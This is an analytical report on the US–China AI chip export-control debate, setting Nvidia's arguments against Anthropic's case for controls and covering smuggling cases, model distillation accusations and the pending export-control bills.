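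DeepSeek had a motive to obtain Blackwell chips. In a 2 December paper on its V3.2 model, the company said it planned to close a gap with the leading American models by using more compute in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. According to earlier reports, Huawei's servers had failed at DeepSeek's training work, though the company could use them to run finished models. Blackwell chips also have circuits that speed up sparse attention, which DeepSeek uses to cut costs by activating only parts of a model at a time.

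None of this proves that the chips were in China. DeepSeek could have gotten much of the same benefit by renting Blackwell servers in Malaysia, which was mostly lawful at the time, and an outsider can't easily tell from a finished model where it was trained. The Information's sources were anonymous, and the summaries mention no serial numbers or shipping records. Invoices or photographs from a DeepSeek site in China would confirm the allegation. Still, the allegation is detailed, and Nvidia should have answered it more fully.

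### China as a close rival

Huang told reporters in Washington on 30 April 2025 that China was "right behind us" in AI. In late September he said on a technology podcast that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chips, joking about the idea that it was years behind. On 5 November the Financial Times quoted him as saying that China "will win" the AI race, which caused more trouble than his earlier remarks. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says No Plan to Ship Chips to China Amid Standoff* (2025) gives his reasons as China's lower energy costs and more favourable regulation.

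Huang softened this in a statement Nvidia published the same day, saying that China was nanoseconds behind America and that America had to win by racing ahead and attracting developers everywhere. Two days later, in Taiwan, he gave reporters a milder account of what he had meant. Although "will win" and "nanoseconds behind" are different forecasts, Huang concluded from both that America should sell its technology more widely.

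In a December 2025 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Huang compared the two countries in each part of the industry. He said China was well ahead in energy and construction speed, and also led in open models, whose weights anyone may download. He said America was generations ahead in chips and that its best models were about six months ahead. This view is much more defensible than either slogan. It also means that, by Huang's own account, America had a large lead in chips, the one thing the export controls restrict.

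For China to win despite that, cheap power would have to make up for weaker chips, which it can do up to a point. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Huawei chips into one system, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's rack, and draws roughly four times the power. According to Tom's Hardware, such systems match Nvidia's on some measures. A country with plenty of electricity can run them if it can manufacture enough chips.

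In May 2026 Huang went further and said that China no longer needed Nvidia's chips because it had "all the chips they need", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate that Nvidia could sell $50 billion worth of chips a year there. Even if China only preferred Nvidia's chips and did not need them, demand on that scale would mean that domestic chips were much worse or too few.

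Near-parity, even if true, is also a weak argument against controls. Huang reasons that the controls don't work because China has nearly caught up despite them. Someone else could conclude from the same narrow gap that America should withhold every chip it can, since a small amount of compute might decide who leads. Choosing between these conclusions requires knowing what China would have achieved without the controls, which can't be determined from the present gap.

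The claim that China is close would be wrong if the best Chinese models fell steadily further behind the best American ones on new and difficult tasks. The forecast that China will win is harder to test in advance, but it would look much less plausible if Chinese developers kept naming a shortage of compute as their main obstacle. DeepSeek came close to saying this in its December paper.

### Huawei and the developers

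The argument about Huawei is the most developed of the four, and part of it does not depend on the smuggling claims. Huang assumed that China would build AI whatever America did. On Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, he said American policy had assumed that China could not make AI chips, and that this was clearly wrong. A week earlier in Taipei, he had called the export controls a "failure". He said Chinese researchers would use their own country's chips instead: "They will use the second-best." SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025) takes the quotation from the Financial Times.

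Nvidia also argues that any order the controls bar it from filling can go to Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker, which spends the revenue on its next design and learns from its customers' complaints. On the May call, Huang said that the controls had strengthened Chinese competitors and that China's $50 billion market was "effectively closed to US industry", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

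Huang also argues that the platform that wins over developers will win in AI. Most of the world's AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. Moving a large project to Huawei's tools takes months of work, and moving it back takes more. In October 2025 Huang said that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that he wanted them building on American technology, as Ma (2025) reported in Fortune. If they move to Huawei instead, Chinese models will run best on Huawei's chips, and a company in Brazil or Indonesia that adopts one of those models has a reason to buy the chips as well.

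Huang compared this to 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. Huawei became the largest supplier of network equipment, helped by a huge home market, and Washington then spent years persuading allies to remove its products. In his prepared statement for House investigators on 1 December 2026, Huang warned against repeating that "mistake" with AI. Hanson (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that Huang omitted the warnings about Huawei and 5G from his Senate statement two days later. In that statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he kept the general principle that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

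The 5G comparison is weaker than it sounds because America had no large maker of mobile network equipment left by the time 5G arrived, so there was no equivalent of Nvidia for export controls to shut out of China. Huawei used low prices and state-backed finance to win 5G contracts against European and Korean rivals. This shows that a Chinese company can turn a strong position at home into sales abroad, but not that selling more American products to China would have prevented it.

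Huang also supported the argument with figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI-chip market, which he put at 95 per cent at the start of the 2020s and 50 per cent in May 2025. By October 2025 he was saying it was zero, and in April 2026 he repeated that it had "dropped to zero". The zero figure was nearly right for new licensed sales until the middle of 2026. But Chinese developers still had the Nvidia chips they had bought lawfully in earlier years, and many rented more abroad, all of which run CUDA.

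Smuggled chips also keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform. If smuggling was large, more developers were still using the platform than the zero figure suggests, and the controls were doing less to push them towards Huawei. This makes Nvidia's position a little uncomfortable, because it could hardly make that argument while denying the smuggling claims.

Two other premises matter more than the market share. The first is that Chinese companies would be free to buy from Nvidia if Washington allowed it. The sales record casts doubt on this, since Beijing held back purchases of the H20 and then the H200 after American officials had approved them. The second is that Huawei has chips to spare. Separate American controls limit the machinery its manufacturers can buy, so it may be unable to make enough chips to meet demand. Nvidia's sales would displace Huawei's if Huawei had unsold stock, but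 if it already sells every chip it can make, they would add to China's compute without taking any sales from Huawei.

This second premise is the easiest to test. The argument that licensed sales starve Huawei of revenue would be weaker if Huawei had a long waiting list for its chips while Chinese companies could also buy H200s. Huang's account in May 2026 tends to support the argument. He said that Huawei had had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and was exporting its technology around the world. Huawei is probably not short of chips if those exports are large, but it may have little to spare if they are small.

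### Military use and theft

In July 2025, Huang told CNN that Americans didn't need to worry about China's military using American chips. He argued that it would avoid them because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, just as the American military would not build on Chinese chips. He also said that China already had plenty of computing power. The following month, Nvidia said that the H20 was not a military product and that the Chinese government had ample domestic chips and would not rely on American ones for its operations. In January 2026, answering a letter from Moolenaar about technical help that Nvidia had given DeepSeek, the company said that China had millions more domestic chips than its military needed. In May 2026, Huang said that China had "more than ample" supplies for national security purposes.

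CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said* (2026) says Huang once expressed certainty that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. It is hard to see how he could have known. In December 2026 he told House investigators that he was unfamiliar with the military uses of his technology, was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, and would defer to the government on such questions, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority, which was hostile to him, wrote that summary, but his lawyers would probably have wanted him to say much the same.

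The reasoning about dependence is sound for some equipment. A military would not want a missile whose guidance computer and spare parts come from the enemy. The reasoning is much less persuasive for training AI models. An army, or a company working for one, can train a model on Nvidia chips this year and run it on Chinese chips next year, even if Washington cuts off the supply of Nvidia chips in the meantime.

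The argument from ample supply has a similar gap, because chips can substitute for one another. Suppose China has enough domestic chips for its military but not for its internet companies as well. Selling Nvidia chips to the internet companies would then free domestic chips for the military, even if the military used no American chips itself. Nvidia would have to answer that the military's needs are so small compared with the national total that it would get its chips in any case. That may well be true, and if so the controls do little about existing military uses, though they might still limit very large military projects in future.

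A purchasing record or technical paper from a Chinese military unit or weapons laboratory would directly refute the claim if it described training a system on restricted Nvidia chips. The known evidence is slightly weaker. CNN reported in November 2026 that at least six Chinese universities on American blacklists said they had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Three of the six, according to the report, which Geraghty quotes, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the armed forces. These universities also teach ordinary engineering, so a purchase by one of them does not prove that anyone used the chips for a weapon. But the report makes it harder to argue that Chinese institutions with military ties avoid American chips for fear of losing the supply.

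Nvidia's argument that China's military won't buy American chips doesn't address the risk of spies copying a company's model weights or a chip designer's files. Huang told the House investigators that he had not been aware of Chinese intelligence's interest in his technology or of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying. So Nvidia doesn't have much of a position on theft with which to answer its critics. It could fairly point out that chip controls don't prevent theft, though the critics would reply that whoever steals a model still needs chips to run it.

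### The administration's case for licensed sales, and AMD's

The Trump administration accepted only part of the Huawei argument. Lutnick defended H20 sales on CNBC in July 2025, saying that America would not sell China its three best chips, but that selling the fourth best was fine because it would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling even an outdated chip would deny Huawei a captive market that it could use to grow and then compete abroad.

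When the administration agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China in December 2025, Trump said that the conditions would protect national security and that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were not part of the deal. He also complained that the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions of dollars on degraded products that nobody wanted. Tom's Hardware describes the policy as a compromise between flooding China with American chips and banning them, which officials hoped would weaken the incentive for Chinese companies to develop their own.

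Huang wanted more than this. Asked in October 2025 whether Nvidia would sell Blackwell chips in China, he said, "I hope so someday", though he had no plans to do so at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chief Still Hopes to Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2025). His argument favors selling Blackwell, since the best chip would do the most to keep developers on American technology. The administration shared that goal and also wanted to preserve the American lead, so it needed a chip good enough that Chinese developers would prefer it to Huawei's, but not good enough to let them catch up.

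That target is difficult to hit, and it moves as Huawei's chips improve. Older Nvidia chips become less attractive, so Washington has to license better ones to keep Nvidia's customers. It went from licensing the H20 to licensing the H200 in five months. The policy therefore tends to allow better chips as Huawei's improve, unless officials are willing at some point to let developers leave Nvidia.

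AMD made a milder version of the argument about developers. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that export controls had a place in national security, but that America should also want the world to adopt its technology. If other countries could not get American chips, she said, other technologies would fill the gap, even if they were not as good at first. AMD had its own licences at stake, but its argument, unlike Huang's, doesn't depend on China being close to winning.

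Even some opponents of the H200 decision accepted the premise about developers. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that competition with China would come down to "whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation globally", and noted that Nvidia agreed. But in *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025), released by his office, he called the administration's approach to exports "haphazard and transactional".

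The administration's case would fail if Beijing kept building up Huawei at the same pace regardless of what Washington licensed. China would get the extra compute, and America would gain no lasting hold on Chinese developers. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks told Bloomberg that China appeared to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. Chinese companies did eventually buy $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in one quarter of 2026, but they could buy H200s to cover a temporary shortage and still move to Huawei once it had enough chips to sell them.

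## The case for controls and the 2025 dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic thinks the United States should not sell China any powerful AI chips, a position that puts it in disagreement with both the Trump administration and Nvidia. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for strict controls since at least January 2025. He thinks Chinese developers are short of compute above all, and that keeping it scarce would preserve an American lead during the few years when AI becomes most powerful and most dangerous. He sees smuggling as a reason to enforce the rules properly.

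### Compute and the value of a lead

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) makes the fullest early case for controls. The submission to the Commerce Department is dated 29 April 2025, about two weeks before the government withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and training compute. According to Anthropic, the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power of chips had doubled only every two years. Most of the growth therefore came from developers using more chips for longer, which is difficult in a country that can't buy them.

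A fixed limit on chips also becomes stricter with time, because American chips keep improving and the ones China may buy do not. Anthropic cited an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that by 2027 training could cost ten times as much on the older, permitted chips as on current ones. That estimate looks high, because chips that double in power every two years take almost seven years to improve tenfold, and the first controls will be only five years old in October 2027. Anthropic's own figures suggest a gap of five or six times. That would still be a serious handicap unless Washington kept licensing better chips, as it later did with the H200.

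Anthropic argued that China's own chipmakers were nowhere near filling the gap. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and was only 14 per cent better on that measure than Huawei's 2019 chip. Efficiency matters less in China, which has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's manufacturing problems were more serious. By Anthropic's figures, only about a fifth of its 910B chips came out of the factory without defects.

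In May 2026 Anthropic published a longer paper on competition with China. The paper cited an estimate that Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, The Decoder reported. If that is roughly right, Huawei may have had the record year Huang described and still had few unsold chips for Nvidia's licensed sales to displace.

Anthropic's best evidence was a statement by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, that the embargo on high-end chips was his company's main constraint. Anthropic was less careful with another of his remarks, that Chinese companies might need two to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same results. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the blog post that accompanied Anthropic's submission, presented this as an effect of the chip restrictions. But in the longer quotation in the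 submission, Liang attributes part of the difference to "data efficiency gaps", so he was at least partly describing weaker training methods. Better research can fix those without new chips, and DeepSeek was famous for such research by April 2025.

The submission also used an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Since late 2021, American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold each year and Chinese developers about threefold. Over three years, that difference alone produces a more than fourfold gap. Anthropic wrote that the controls had "seemingly" slowed China, and was right to hedge, because the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the first controls. Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology who gave written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, attributed the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories to limited capital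 as well as the controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Anthropic cared so much about a lead of a few years because it expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. It said the first nation to build them would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Much of the disagreement with Huang depends on this forecast. If AI is like 5G, as Huang suggests, the country that sells its technology most widely over a decade or two does best, and giving up the Chinese market is a large loss. But if the decisive period is short and starts soon, market share in the 2030s matters much less than who has the most chips now.

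The lead is also supposed to make AI safer. American developers with a two-year lead can hold back a model for several months of testing and still be ahead, but with a three-month lead they can't. But American companies also race one another, and a lead over China doesn't make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wait for each other. That would take an agreement or a law. Still, Congress could much more easily pass a law slowing American developers if it didn't give China the lead.

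Anthropic took the same case to Congress. Tarun Chhabra, who runs its national security policy, told a Senate committee on 2 December 2025 that access to chips was the most significant factor the United States could control in the competition. Chhabra (2025) also quoted Xi Jinping's statement to China's Politburo in April that the country must "face up to the gap" in core technologies, and called it a rare admission of vulnerability. Huang could have cited the same speech in support of his own position, since Xi's answer to the gap was that China should develop the technologies itself. Trump announced the H200 sales the week after Chhabra testified.

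### Smuggling as a problem of enforcement

Anthropic says chips leak because the government does too little to enforce the rules. In its submission, it asked for more money for BIS and closer review of small orders. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer in most countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would place many orders just below the limit. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Those agreements would have dealt with remote access from China, which BIS did not restrict in this way until November 2026.

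Export controls could let many smuggled chips through and still stop China from building AI at the largest scale. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the most powerful systems would need millions of chips. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $23,500 for an H100, so a million would cost more than $23 billion before any smuggler's markup. The smuggling networks that The Information found in 2024 had completed deals worth a little over $100 million each, so it would take more than 200 such deals to assemble a million chips. This argument would fail if smugglers were moving hundreds of thousands of chips a year, because a modest increase in BIS's budget would not stop a trade of that size.

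Some of Anthropic's examples were poor. It described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. These were almost certainly not AI chips, since they were worth $12 million in total, or about $226 each, and the shipments began two years before the AI-chip controls. The $390 million fraud case in Singapore was far more relevant, though the link Anthropic drew between the servers in that case and DeepSeek seems to have come from the press rather than prosecutors.

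### "Tall tales"

Anthropic published its blog post on 30 April 2025. Most of it condensed the submission, but nearly all the attention went to one sentence, in which the company wrote that smugglers had evaded export controls by "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters".

The press had reported Nvidia's reply by 1 May. The company's spokesperson told American firms to focus on innovation and dismissed as "tall tales" the idea that anyone could smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. The rest of the statement, which Newsio (2025) reprinted from CNBC, was about Anthropic's motives: "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic answered that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company" and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented (Nolan, *Nvidia slams Anthropic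 for telling ‘tall tales’*, 2025).

Nvidia and Anthropic were both lobbying over the Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May. Huang had recently told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia would have to "retreat from the rest of the world" if the rule took effect unchanged. Anthropic opposed any delay, saying that Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips. A few days before the deadline, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule, as Nvidia had wanted.

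### The customs cases behind the anecdotes

Both incidents happened. In November 2022 Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau to Zhuhai with 202 processors and nine smartphones inside a false belly, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022). She told an officer she was five or six months pregnant, but she looked further along. Liu judged from the photograph that the processors were Intel's Alder Lake chips, which go into ordinary desktop computers (*Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*).

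The American controls on AI chips did not cover desktop processors like these. The motive was probably to avoid tax. Club386's *Core blimey! Smuggler straps 306 CPUs in girdle*, about a similar case, points out that mainland China charges 13 per cent value-added tax and Hong Kong charges none. Anthropic could easily have checked this, since the news article in its footnote has "Intel Alder Lake CPUs" in the title.

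On 28 April 2023, Hong Kong customs officers stopped a supposedly empty car leaving by the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau (Hong Kong Customs, 2023). They found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters in the boot, as well as 70 computer display cards, and arrested the driver and passenger. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identified the cards as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a 2014 workstation model that sold for about $160.

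That identification is a little odd, because customs called the cards "high-value", but the official valuation rules out data-centre chips. Officers valued the lobsters and cards together at about HK$600,000 (US$77,000). Even if the lobsters were worth nothing, the cards would have averaged $1,100 each, less than a twentieth of the price of an H100.

Nvidia was wrong to dismiss the smuggling incidents as tales, but Anthropic was also wrong to present them as ways around export controls. Anthropic had mentioned processors and GPUs, but Nvidia ridiculed the idea of hiding "large, heavy" equipment under a false belly, which Anthropic had not quite claimed. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* noted at the time that the cases were real but involved small parts, not the rack-scale servers that train leading models.

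Tom's Hardware also thought the cases were probably a small part of the smuggling taking place, but they are poor evidence for that. Somebody who hides desktop processors under their clothes is dodging tax on goods worth tens of thousands of dollars, and can work alone. Diverting AI servers takes shell companies, freight forwarders and a buyer with millions to spend. The lobster case shows at most that a car could carry a valuable load of AI chips. Nvidia also sold the H100 as a card that fits into an ordinary server, and 70 cards would have been worth about $1.6 million. A few car trips could supply a university laboratory, but not a large data centre.

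Anthropic had better evidence than the lobster example in the same part of its submission, including the Singapore case and The Information's reporting on smuggling networks. Putting the lobster example in its blog post gave Nvidia an easy way to dismiss smuggling without discussing either.

### Huang and Amodei later in 2025

The quarrel became more personal in June, when Huang told reporters at the VivaTech conference in Paris that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said. The immediate subject was Amodei's prediction that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang also claimed that Amodei thought AI was so frightening and expensive that only Anthropic should build it. He said companies that wanted to develop AI safely should do it in the open.

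Amodei answered at the end of July on the Big Technology podcast. He called Huang's claim an "outrageous lie" and said he had never suggested anything like it. He said he wanted a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices. Anthropic's submission on chips doesn't support Huang's version either. The rules it defended would have let OpenAI and Google buy all the chips they could afford for data centres in the United States. The rules would have hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though, and Huang could fairly have complained about that.

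The White House published its AI Action Plan the same month, about a week after Nvidia announced that the administration would let H20 sales resume. Anthropic welcomed much of the plan but said that strict export controls remained a crucial next step.

In September Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Later that month, on the podcast where he called China "nanoseconds behind", Huang said that "China hawk" was a badge of shame. In October David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Nvidia had said something similar in May, but Sacks was responding to an Anthropic co-founder's essay about AI risk, not chips. Amodei replied a week later in a statement defending the company's record and pointing out that it had given up revenue by cutting off Chinese-owned customers. Despite the feud,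 Nvidia agreed in November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

### Where other developers and cloud companies stood

Anthropic campaigned harder for chip controls than any other large American developer, but most of the others did not simply side with Nvidia. In 2025 they argued mainly about the Diffusion Rule, which limited sales to friendly countries as well as to China, so a company could oppose it and still want to keep the best chips from Chinese buyers.

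OpenAI's position was at first the closest to Anthropic's. In March 2025 it asked the White House to keep the rule's three tiers, with China in the lowest, and to admit more countries to the top tier. By August its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more doubtful. He told reporters his instinct was that chip export controls would not work, because China might build its own factories or find workarounds.

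Microsoft objected to the Diffusion Rule's limits on countries such as Switzerland and India. Its president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that customers there would turn to Chinese suppliers, though he supported security standards to keep advanced chips out of the wrong hands. In March, Google complained that the rule overburdened American cloud companies and asked for "balanced" controls. Meta concentrated on defending open models. In the autumn, Microsoft backed a bill that would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly backed it privately. Neither Google nor Meta had taken a public position on the bill when the Wall Street Journal reported on it that November.

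Anthropic looked more isolated in July 2026, when Huang organised an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that had declined. But the letter was about models that anyone may download, so signing it is weak evidence of a company's views on chips. OpenAI shared some of Anthropic's worries about Chinese developers. It had sent the House of Representatives a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying its models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

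### Copied models and the quarrel in 2026

Amodei's language grew harsher after the administration approved H200 sales. At Davos in January 2026, he compared exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (TBPN Digest, 2026). He repeated the comparison that month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, adding that selling chips to spread American technology was like boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

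The analogy is exaggerated, since a warhead has one purpose and most AI chips in China are used for ordinary commercial work. But it points to a problem with Huang's argument about developers. Keeping Chinese companies on Nvidia's platform gains Nvidia customers without giving the United States any say over what those companies build.

In February Anthropic also accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and of training their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" and takes much less compute than training from scratch. Developers often do it with their own models. Anthropic objected to the deception and the scale. Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights, because the copier never gets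 the original model, and from smuggling, because it requires no forbidden chips.

Anthropic could see the accounts and the questions on its own systems, so it was in a good position to know that the copying took place. But nobody outside the Chinese laboratories can easily measure how much of a model's ability came from copying Claude and how much from the laboratory's own work.

Distillation gives Anthropic an answer to Huang's claim that China has nearly caught up despite the controls. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" and said Chinese laboratories had come close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. On this account, the gap between the best models can be narrow even if China is severely short of chips.

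*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, criticised the paper for unfounded confidence and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. The criticism has some merit. In 2025 Anthropic took DeepSeek's difficulties as proof that the controls worked, and in 2026 it attributed the success of Chinese models largely to evasion and copying. Both could be true, but a theory that can explain either result needs a clearer test, such as whether a Chinese model trained on Chinese chips, without any distilled data, can match the best American ones.

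The argument resumed in the middle of that July, when Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through distillation, as Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). Moonshot then released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials considered restrictions and sanctions, which prompted the open letter, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business.

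In a post on 27 July, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated such a ban, which he said would protect American companies from competition without stopping the Chinese army from using a secret model. He asked instead for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against smuggling and large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He also made a narrower claim for chip controls than Anthropic's earlier language had suggested. He wrote that distillation could bring China "to within a few months" of the American frontier, but that China could not overtake the United States without American chips.

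This makes the case for controls easier to defend but less useful for safety. If China can't overtake the United States, people who fear permanent Chinese military superiority have much less to worry about. But if China stays only a few months behind, American developers can't stop for a year of safety work without losing their lead, however few chips China has. Amodei therefore needs action against distillation as much as chip controls.

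Amodei took up that problem in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that the industry should slow down. He also wanted Washington to end Chinese purchases of powerful chips, act against smugglers and restrict Chinese companies' use of rented computing in other countries, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He thought such measures could widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call to slow development, though that did not commit them to his position on chips.

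China's commerce ministry was hostile, as Stan's headline suggests. In the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), industry commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking both cooperation with China and restrictions on it. The two aims are compatible in principle, since rival powers have negotiated arms limits while trying to stay ahead. But a government has little reason to slow down if it expects its rival to use the extra time to pull further ahead.

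Amodei more or less accepted this difficulty on 6 December 2026, three days after Huang's Senate testimony. In a post on X, he opposed an American pause unless China joined it, which he thought was worth trying for even though he called the chances "very low". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports his estimate that a worldwide pause could give researchers at least another year or two for safety work. He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China through security and export measures while Beijing limited its own AI out of fear for the Communist Party's hold on power. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists chip controls and limits on distillation among the measures he proposed. That plan requires no formal agreement from China, but it depends on Chinese leaders fearing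 their own AI systems more than falling behind America's.

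## The export-control bills and the campaign against them

Most of the chip controls are regulations, so an administration can loosen them without asking Congress. The Trump administration loosened those on the H200 within six weeks of announcing that it would. Starting in May 2025, members of both parties introduced bills that would write limits into law or make exported chips easier to trace. Nvidia helped stop the bill that got furthest in 2025, but a year later three others were close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.

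| Bill | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require checks that exported AI chips have not gone astray | Due to join the fiscal 2027 defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first refusal on chips bound for China | Passed the Senate in October 2025; negotiators dropped it that December |
| SAFE Chips Act | Freeze the export limits of late 2025 for 30 months | Not among the measures chosen for the defence bill |
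| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales for a time and let Congress review other licences | Due to join the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend BIS's powers to the renting of chips | Pending as a separate bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Due to join the defence bill |

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require some form of location verification on every controlled AI chip before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user.

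The bill suggested that the government might allow exporters to make larger and faster shipments to more countries if it could see where the chips were.

Support came from both parties. The U.S. House companion bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, led by Bill Huizenga of Michigan. BillTrack50 lists nine sponsors in the Senate, including the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Brian Schatz.

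Supporters argued that smuggling was already helping China's best laboratories. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group allied to a hawkish Washington think tank, cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The group's other example was Taiwanese-made chips found inside Huawei's processors, but tracking software on Nvidia's chips would not have caught those, because they were not Nvidia products.

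The House softened the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), let exporters use site audits or certificates from an American company instead of electronic checks. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That figure excludes chipmakers' spending to meet the new licence conditions.

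In June 2026 Huizenga offered another rewrite for the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Under this version Commerce would study the options first and issue a final rule within a year. Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company, and could waive them if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. The waiver could matter a great deal, because Nvidia's general argument against controls is that they help Huawei compete.

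### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The electronic method in these drafts relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In an optical cable, light covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). A check would work roughly like this:

1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose position is known, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
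2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered.
3. The server measures the round trip. Each millisecond allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip, because the signal has to go both ways.
4. Other landmark servers repeat the test. The chip must lie in the area where all the resulting circles overlap.

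If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in three milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, so it could be in Singapore or southern Malaysia. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so delaying replies won't help a chip in China pass the test. Ordinary network congestion also slows replies, so a chip that hasn't been smuggled may sometimes fail and need another test.

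Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A difference of 20 miles changes the round-trip time by only a third of a millisecond. The method is therefore accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish between neighbouring data centres.

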